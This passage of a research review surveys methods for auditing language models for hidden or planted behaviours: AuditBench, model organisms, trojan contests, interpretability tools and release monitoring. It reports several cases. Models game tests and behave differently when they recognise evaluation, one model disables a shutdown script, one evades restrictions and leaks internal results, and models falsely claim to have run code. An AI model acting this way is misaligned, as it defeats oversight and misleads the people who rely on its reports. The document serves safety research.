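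| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

In text completion, the model is given raw text to continue, without the usual chat markers. The three most successful tools made no difference when the agent had to write its own prompts, but they improved once an auxiliary model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them all and returned the results.

The white-box tools helped with only some models. The next table shows the difference between the success rate with a white-box tool, averaged across five tools, and the rate with chat alone.

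| Behaviour planted with | Confessions suppressed with | Change from white-box tools (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Edited conversations | +6.7 |
| Demonstrations | Edited conversations | +0.9 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Demonstrations | KTO | −3.8 |

These changes almost exactly cancel out, so the average white-box tool gave no benefit across the whole benchmark. That average slightly understates most of the tools because honesty steering lowers it. The other four, which included a second kind of steering based on prefilled confessions, averaged about 39%, a little better than chat and far below the best black-box tools.

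The black-box gains also depended on how the models were trained. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations. It probably works well on the document-trained models because it prompts a model to produce the kind of text that planted the behaviour. On the models trained with both demonstrations and KTO, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none gained more than 2.1 points.

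Like the hidden-objectives game, AuditBench can't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones.

### When a tool's evidence helps

One of the 14 behaviours is scepticism about regulating AI. The model expresses it only when a conversation turns to specific legislation, so an auditor who never brings up legislation will not see it. In the version planted with documents and suppressed with edited conversations, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model.

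With sparse autoencoders, the agent succeeded eight times, compared with once without them. The tool ran the model on 50 general prompts and listed the features that were active. These included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, which are unexpected in answers to general questions. The agent then asked about AI policy until the model's bias against AI regulation became clear. If the tool had made no difference, a gap this large would occur only about 1.5% of the time. However, the designers chose this case as an example of a tool that helped.

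Activation oracles raised the count to 14 of 16. Generated prompts raised it to 15, with either prefilling or text completion. So the activations contained useful evidence about the behaviour, but an auditor without access to the weights could do just as well.

Black-box methods had a clearer advantage on the model that praises Anthropic's staff, where none of the white-box tools helped. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

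Tools often produced good evidence that the agent then failed to use well. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it. Agents neglected some tools, and never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools misled them. A model steered towards honesty often admitted to faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Petri's transcripts raised the agent's success on a model that defers to users from 17 of 64 runs to 41. But they lowered it on an animal-welfare behaviour from 60 to 37, because agents that had read the transcripts asked far fewer questions of their own.

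The last reason is that recognising evidence is easier than forming a hypothesis from it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint to someone who already knows about the cheating, but the agents mostly went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding.

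A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even when Anthropic released it in 2025, might waste less. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of scaffolding may matter less as agents improve, but their benchmark doesn't show how much of the gap would remain.

### Whether planted behaviours are realistic

The games are useful only if planted behaviours resemble the ones that auditors worry about. The most direct challenge came from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They took 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow subjects and compared each with its original. For the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts, they computed the average difference

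δ = (activation in the fine-tuned model) − (activation in the original)

The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, yet δ often revealed its subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking, translating δ into tokens produced words like "culinary". Using δ as a steering vector made a model trained on risky financial advice answer a request for a joke with tips on high-growth stocks. An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

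Minder and colleagues suspect that the models had overfitted to training data on a single topic. The trace this leaves would make white-box tools look more effective than they are. Cywiński and colleagues had already encountered a similar problem. They report in a footnote that white-box tools were unrealistically effective on the taboo models in an earlier draft, and they retrained the taboo and user-gender models with ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related data.

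Mixing in unrelated data removed most of the trace in Minder and colleagues' experiments, but it doesn't work reliably. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They used up to seven training recipes per quirk and adjusted them so that the models showed the quirk about equally often. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in other data made the quirk substantially harder to read in two, substantially easier in two, and no different in four.

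The choice of recipe mattered a great deal, but a recipe that made one quirk easy to read could make another hard. When Szablewski and colleagues trained new models to imitate the quirky ones, the oracles' average accuracy fell from 41% to 16%. The best results also generally required comparison with the original model, which an auditor of a new frontier model may not have. A tool's score on one set of planted models is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on another set, let alone on a model that nobody tampered with.

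Crude training can also bias the results the other way. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 published models with a hidden decision rule and found that planting the rule had damaged their general abilities. Their chat quality was 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from its reasoning. Retraining with a gentler method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, repaired much of this damage. The logit lens then improved most on the models whose abilities had recovered most, so some poor results for white-box tools such as this one may come from damage to the models.

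Wang and colleagues also suggest moving a trained model part of the way back towards the original:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_trained

When q is 0.7, every weight is 70% of the way from its original value to its trained one. The developer looks for a q that keeps the planted behaviour and restores as much of the model's other original behaviour as possible.

### Simpler methods and natural behaviour

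Even where a white-box tool works, an auditor may not need it. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of describing how two models' answers differ. In the first, a language model reads both answers to each of 1,000 real user prompts, notes the differences and summarises those that recur. In the second, a separate model with a sparse autoencoder reads the answers, and the features whose frequency differs most are selected. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the language model's descriptions were usually more helpful. For example, the language model reported that a new version of Google's Gemini used tables to organise information, whereas the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

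Neither method discovered the hidden assumption about the user's gender in one of Cywiński and colleagues' models. Both correctly reported that its answers were shorter and worse than the original model's, but this was a side effect of the fine-tuning. Few of the prompts were likely to elicit the assumption, so the answers hardly showed it. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have exposed it. Their comparison is a reason to doubt the usefulness of sparse autoencoders for analysing text, but not for analysing the suspect model's activations.

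A test in August 2026 was more damaging because it used behaviour that nobody had planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran models on ordinary user prompts, looked for surprising answers and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameter names, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the researchers changed them to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30 answers.

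The researchers then showed another AI model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also consult activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in a sentence or two. None of these tools improved predictions for either of the two suspect models, or with predictors from any of three companies. An overnight automated search for better prompts and settings didn't change this result.

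The paper's explanation is that planted behaviours look out of place. If the word "gold" shows up in a model's activations but nowhere in the conversation, an auditor knows what to ask about. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter name. The tools tended to mention this cause but almost never linked it to the behaviour. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour.

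This explanation carries some weight because Samuel Marks, the first author of the hidden-objectives paper and a designer of AuditBench, is one of the four authors. But predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering an unknown flaw. The predictor already knew the behaviour and had a candidate cause, so the test left out the stage at which the AI-regulation agent got its help. Anyone with access to the model could also have found the answer by running the edited prompt. The authors accept this but reply that a test needs checkable answers. In their view, a tool's failure on cases people can check is a bad sign for cases they can't, such as whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested.

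Sheshadri and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the models in AuditBench may be easier to audit than ones whose flaws arose more diffusely. Because nobody knows which kind of training best imitates future models, they recommend testing every tool on models trained in many different ways. Their results show why this is sound advice for comparing tools, but it can't establish that any of these models is close enough to future ones.

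### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

In November 2026, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, proposed a test that needs neither the right prompt nor a reading of the activations. It measures how easily a model learns the behaviour that the auditor suspects. The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour and briefly trains the model on them, but lets the training change only a random fraction p of the adjustable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up under tighter limits than one that doesn't. The measure is

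R = (behaviour score after training a fraction p) / (behaviour score after training all of them)

If a judge scores the model's behaviour at 32 after training 5% of the parameters and at 50 after training all of them, R is 0.64. If p is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour. Useful values were usually between 3% and 25%.

Kane and colleagues first made five pairs of small models. In each pair, one model always behaved well, while the other, like the sleeper agents, misbehaved only when a condition was met, namely when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. One such model stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten kinds of prompting attack, including prefilling, brought out the misbehaviour about equally often in both models, so the attacks couldn't distinguish them. After 5% of the parameters were trained,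 the model with the hidden behaviour showed more of it in all five pairs.

The method also distinguished seven of the smaller AuditBench models from their original model, most clearly at 10–20%. Here the examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour. For the model sceptical about AI regulation, the examples were answers that dismissed internal safety checks and urged rapid deployment. Kane and colleagues had selected these seven partly because they showed their behaviours clearly, so the others might be harder to distinguish.

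Some results concern behaviours that nobody planted. Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress after several turns of a frustrating conversation, and two comparable models don't. Training 15–25% of the parameters was enough to bring distress to its full level in Gemma but not in the other two. This isn't just because Gemma learns every behaviour quickly. In a separate comparison, training 5% of its parameters was nearly enough for distress, but learning to answer in Greek or to fill its answers with references to birds required at least 25%.

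Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. An earlier search through a very large number of prompts had found this behaviour, but no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. At 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours, which agrees with the search. This is weaker evidence than the result for Gemma, because safety training presumably makes a model resist recommending drugs. That behaviour would be harder to learn whether or not the model had a hidden tendency to make false claims about code.

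Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour, and they did not compare it with other tools in a realistic audit. After a positive result, the auditor still has to find out when the behaviour occurs. The auditor also has to suspect the behaviour before testing for it. An auditor who had never considered that Qwen might invent test runs would have had no examples to train it on.

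## How research effort moved, and what is checked in released models

Most of the trojan contests took place between 2020 and 2024, and most of the auditing games in 2025 and 2026. The Trojan Detection Challenge ran in 2022 and 2023, SaTML hosted two trojan contests in 2024, and TrojAI was still producing new language models for its contestants that October. Researchers have only partly shifted from trojans to audits.

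IARPA presented TrojAI to prospective bidders in February 2019, and the research started in 2020. In 2022 the agency extended the programme into a second phase, which covered more kinds of model and added work on removing trojans. The teams could start on large language models only after February 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, one of the first with weights that researchers could download. Reese and colleagues list DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, among the developments since the programme ended, so the research had probably finished by about then, less than two years after work on large language models became possible.

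TrojAI ended before its problem was solved. Reese and colleagues say that nobody can yet remove a trojan completely without damaging the model, and they call large language models a security crisis. They write that it "feels that TrojAI is ending too soon", and that other programmes at IARPA and at DARPA, the US military's research agency, are looking to continue the work. They don't name these programmes, and IARPA lists no successor on its TrojAI page.

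The programme began with image classifiers that mislabelled what they were shown, but by the end Reese and colleagues were worried about language models that write vulnerable code and AI agents that behave deceptively. These are much closer to the subjects of auditing games. Reese and colleagues had also hoped that more outside researchers would take part.

Research on trojans continued in computer security. BAIT, the Purdue team's scanner for language models, appeared in 2025 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had published Neural Cleanse in 2019 and MNTD in 2021. Microsoft's scanner and two of the theoretical results on detectability date from 2026.

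The growth of interpretability is easier to show. Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, says that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a network, has grown from "a handful of researchers five years ago to hundreds today". *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30–60 full-time researchers work on its more practical branch, which includes detecting hidden goals. Neither figure counts trojan researchers, so they can't be used to show that their number fell.

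### Trojans as a test of interpretability tools

In 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed using planted trojans to test interpretability tools, the tools that explain networks. A good tool ought to rediscover a flaw that somebody else has planted, and because the flaw is known, researchers can check the result. According to Hendrycks and Woodside, transparency researchers had set themselves this goal and not met it.

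One of the two SaTML contests in 2024 used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet that contained 16 trojans. The organisers told contestants about 12 of them and kept four secret. Contestants used their tools to produce pictures of each trigger. The organisers then showed the pictures to 100 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

Researchers from TrojAI entered a tool called FEUD, which had the second-highest average recognition rate. It first uses a form of trigger inversion to search for a patch. Because this search can succeed by drawing the target class, FEUD penalises patches that resemble that class. An image-and-text model then describes the patch in words, and a diffusion model uses the description to redraw the patch as a realistic image. The table groups FEUD's results on the 12 known trojans by kind of trigger.

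| Kind of trigger | Example | Attack success rate (%) | People who recognised it, average (%) | People who recognised it, range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A clownfish sticker | 92–98 | 59 | 17–92 |
| Style of the whole image | Elephant skin | 82–100 | 12.5 | 5–27 |
| Object in the scene | A fork | 31–43 | 63 | 3–88 |

People did no better than chance on the style triggers. Two of FEUD's descriptions suggest this was because its search drew something like the target, despite the penalty. The jaguar style made the network output "vizsla", a breed of dog, and FEUD's description of its patch was a dog standing in the grass. The elephant-skin style made the network output "ice cream", and FEUD's description was a plate of food. FEUD's designers built it mainly for patches, but most other contestants also did poorly on styles.

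How often a trigger worked poorly predicted whether people could recognise it. A fork set off its trojan only 31% of the time, yet 85% of people recognised FEUD's picture of it, while the elephant-skin style worked every time and only 5% recognised it.

Even the successes would be hard to repeat in an audit. The respondents had a list of eight possible triggers, which an auditor does not have. Contestants also knew most of the trojans beforehand, so they could keep adjusting a tool until its pictures looked right.

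### Arguments over interpretability

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people need to understand AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. He set Anthropic the goal of being able to use interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

A month earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had published a much less hopeful assessment of sparse autoencoders, the field's most popular tool. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a task that people outside interpretability cared about, and chose detecting users who want help with something harmful. They reasoned that a probe restricted to a few interpretable features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data, and so should work better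 on unfamiliar requests.

They trained probes on 4,046 examples from Google's Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets. The test examples included harmful requests disguised in new ways and harmless requests that looked harmful. An ordinary linear probe classified even these almost perfectly. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature failed to fit its training examples. With about 20 features, it fitted them and did well on new examples of the same kind, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones.

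Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues then trained an ordinary linear probe on an autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. This probe could use every feature at once but still did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had apparently lost information that the task needed.

The autoencoders did help by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, a difference the probes could have exploited. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect such dataset flaws about as well. Smith and colleagues decided to work less on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had put too much effort into them.

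These results matter less for auditing than they might seem to, because the probe won on a task where researchers already had labelled examples of their target. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at DeepMind (2025) drew much the same distinction later that year in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*. They called sparse autoencoders a powerful tool for discovery but recommended building a dataset whenever there is something definite to study. AuditBench, which came out the following year, gives some reason to doubt sparse autoencoders even for discovery, since its black-box tools did better overall.

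Nanda and colleagues also announced that they had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would instead work on specific safety problems, using whatever method was simplest. They thought they had wasted much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders reproduce activations, because nobody could say how useful a given improvement was. They now wanted every project to succeed at a "proxy task", an objective test that stands in for the real goal. They gave the hidden-objectives game as one example.

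Proxy tasks can mislead too. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that reacts only when a model openly plans to lie. It would score very well on a benchmark full of such plans but miss a model that deceives strategically. They also hold research on model organisms to a higher standard than research on frontier models, because an artificial flaw may have quirks that real ones lack.

Readers criticised the announcement for opposite reasons. One commenter, who had worked on the 2021 roadmap, wrote that they had left interpretability out of it because they doubted the mechanistic approach, and that this outcome was "entirely foreseeable". Another thought that choosing research for its expected payoff within a few years steers people away from major discoveries, which tend to come from curiosity. This commenter argued that nobody could have predicted the practical value of Newton's mechanics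 before it existed. A third replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. Nanda and colleagues partly accept the argument for curiosity-driven research. They want some of the field to continue with basic science, but think researchers already drift towards it more than they should.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move a year later. It used to concentrate on fully understanding how networks work and now favours research that could help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). DeepMind's team had changed course partly because simpler methods kept outperforming its own, but Lindsey's main reasons have more to do with the models. People who monitor AI systems rely heavily on reading the systems' written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at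 solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The second reason is that Claude and other models have misbehaved in real settings, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Someone then has to find out why, and the answer may depend on what the model was representing internally when it acted. Unlike in most auditing games, the investigators already know about the behaviour and are looking for its cause. The need Lindsey describes is real, but current tools may not meet it, since interpretability tools failed to improve predictions at this task in Karvonen and colleagues' August 2026 test.

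### Reading individual neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. One neuron in an early image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers came to think that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons when they have too few neurons to give each concept its own, so the concepts have to be separated before they can be studied. Several papers in 2026 challenged this view.

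Part of the disagreement is about how to judge a neuron. In a current language model, a neuron adds

a · w

to the information passing through the model, where a is the neuron's activation on the current token and w is a vector that training has fixed. One can ask which texts make a large, or what adding w does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that is active on text about a password-cracking program and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts have nothing in common, but the neuron does the same thing in both cases. It adds "John", for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist. Shone and Dunlap, who are both at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

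The activation a can be positive or negative, so a neuron can have one job in each direction. Cammarata calls these directions poles in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. From preliminary checks of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns that the Qwen percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

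Reading neurons would also be impractical if too many of them mattered at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Goodfire reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each token raised another Qwen model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used these to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The accuracy was this high partly because the comparison was with random text, in which a specialised neuron is usually inactive.

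A research group soon replied with *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a November 2026 post that measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in their loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. In the model that Goodfire had tested, the share was about 18% rather than 7.8% once the group counted a component that Goodfire had left alone.

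The two sets of results are compatible. Most neurons may have a describable function, and a large model may still use hundreds of thousands of them on each token. No person could examine that many, so an auditor would need software to choose the relevant ones.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried this on planted flaws, including trojans. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and report that the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. The method requires the original model, a limitation it shares with many of the auditing methods tested earlier. For detecting harmful text, neurons generally beat keyword searches but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so the advantage of labels that Smith and colleagues found remains.

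The roadmap warned in 2021 that a dangerous ability might be obscured rather than removed. Shone and Dunlap also tested this possibility in models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of deleting it, and some worked through something like a trojan. If so, a developer who tries to remove a hazardous capability may end up creating hidden functionality.

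### What checks on released models have found

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the evidence about a model's behaviour into three kinds. Fixed tests measure known risks, monitoring covers what models do during training and in use, and adversarial auditing deliberately looks for failures. All three depend mainly on behaviour, although interpretability tools can contribute to each.

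Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, automates part of the adversarial work. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, such as an employee asking the model under test to hide a safety problem. An auditor model then plays the employee, makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use, and adapts to its responses over many turns. A third model scores the transcripts for traits such as deception, so that people can read the worst ones first. Petri can cover far more situations than a human team, but people still have to think of the situations and the traits. The tested model may also detect that the employee is invented.

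Behavioural testing can be enough to explain a strange result. Nanda and colleagues describe an experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve mathematical problems and was told that it would be shut down partway through. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether to prioritise the problems or the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They had planned to use white-box methods only if simpler ones failed, so they did not need them.

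Behavioural testing alone gave the wrong answer for Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. Anthropic's researchers found that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When they built a steering vector for this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had hoped would provide cleaner vectors for this work, did no better than ordinary steering.

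This is probably the clearest case in which interpretability changed the result of an audit before release. The 8% is harder to interpret than the 0%. Subtracting the vector only partly removed the model's awareness, so the true rate might be higher. But steering can also change a model in other ways, so the true rate might be lower. In AuditBench, for example, models steered towards honesty confessed to faults they didn't have. The experiment shows fairly convincingly that the original score was unreliable, but we can't tell from it how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave with real users.

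Other problems appeared only when people used the models for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. When it met a restriction on what it could do, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models usually gave up. In one case it published results that it had been told to share only inside the company. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, partly because the company had designed them for models that work for shorter periods, during which persistence matters less.

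OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, since each action could seem acceptable by itself. When OpenAI replayed some of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be low in severity. After several weeks of renewed use, OpenAI had seen no further serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

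Both companies have since published more cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October report on unintended actions Claude took during evaluations and internal use. These collections are useful, but they can't show what share of problems testing catches before release, because each company decides what to report.

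Developers have also started to search real-world usage for problems that nobody has identified yet. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes having a reasoning model read users' responses to a deployed model, since their reactions can reveal that it did something wrong. This comes closer than most tests to the roadmap's idea of scanning for the unknown. It should work best for failures that annoy or surprise people, and less well for biases that users never notice.

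OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company now monitors its own internal use in layers. The first layer consists of activation probes, a fairly simple white-box tool that is in regular use here. The second is a model that reviews the agents' work. Next come an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, and then people respond.

### Why these audits have no miss rate

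A miss rate is the share of a model's flaws that an audit fails to find. Researchers can calculate it in an auditing game because they planted the flaws, but they can't calculate it for a released model because nobody knows how many flaws it has.

Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake, and their solution shows what is missing here. Suppose two teams audit the same model independently. The first finds 12 problems, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so if it also found half of all the problems, the total is

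12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 16 different problems, so they missed about four. But this estimate works only if every problem is equally easy to find and the teams' chances of finding it are unrelated. Hidden functionality breaks both assumptions. If one team misses a problem because its trigger is rare or because the model recognises tests, the other team will probably miss it too. If the model had ten more problems of that kind, neither list would change and the estimate would still be 20.

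Rare problems are also much more likely to appear in use than in testing. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 similar tasks has about a 10% chance of catching it, while ten million tasks in real use would produce about 100 cases. Test tasks also usually differ from real ones, as OpenAI found with its long-running model.

Replaying past incidents shows only how many known failures a new monitor would have caught, because a failure enters the collection only after somebody has noticed it. Simulated attacks, like planted flaws, are limited to what their designers choose to include. Developers can count some of their misses later, when a problem that testing should have found turns up in use. That count is a minimum, and it is least informative about the behaviours that are hardest to notice.
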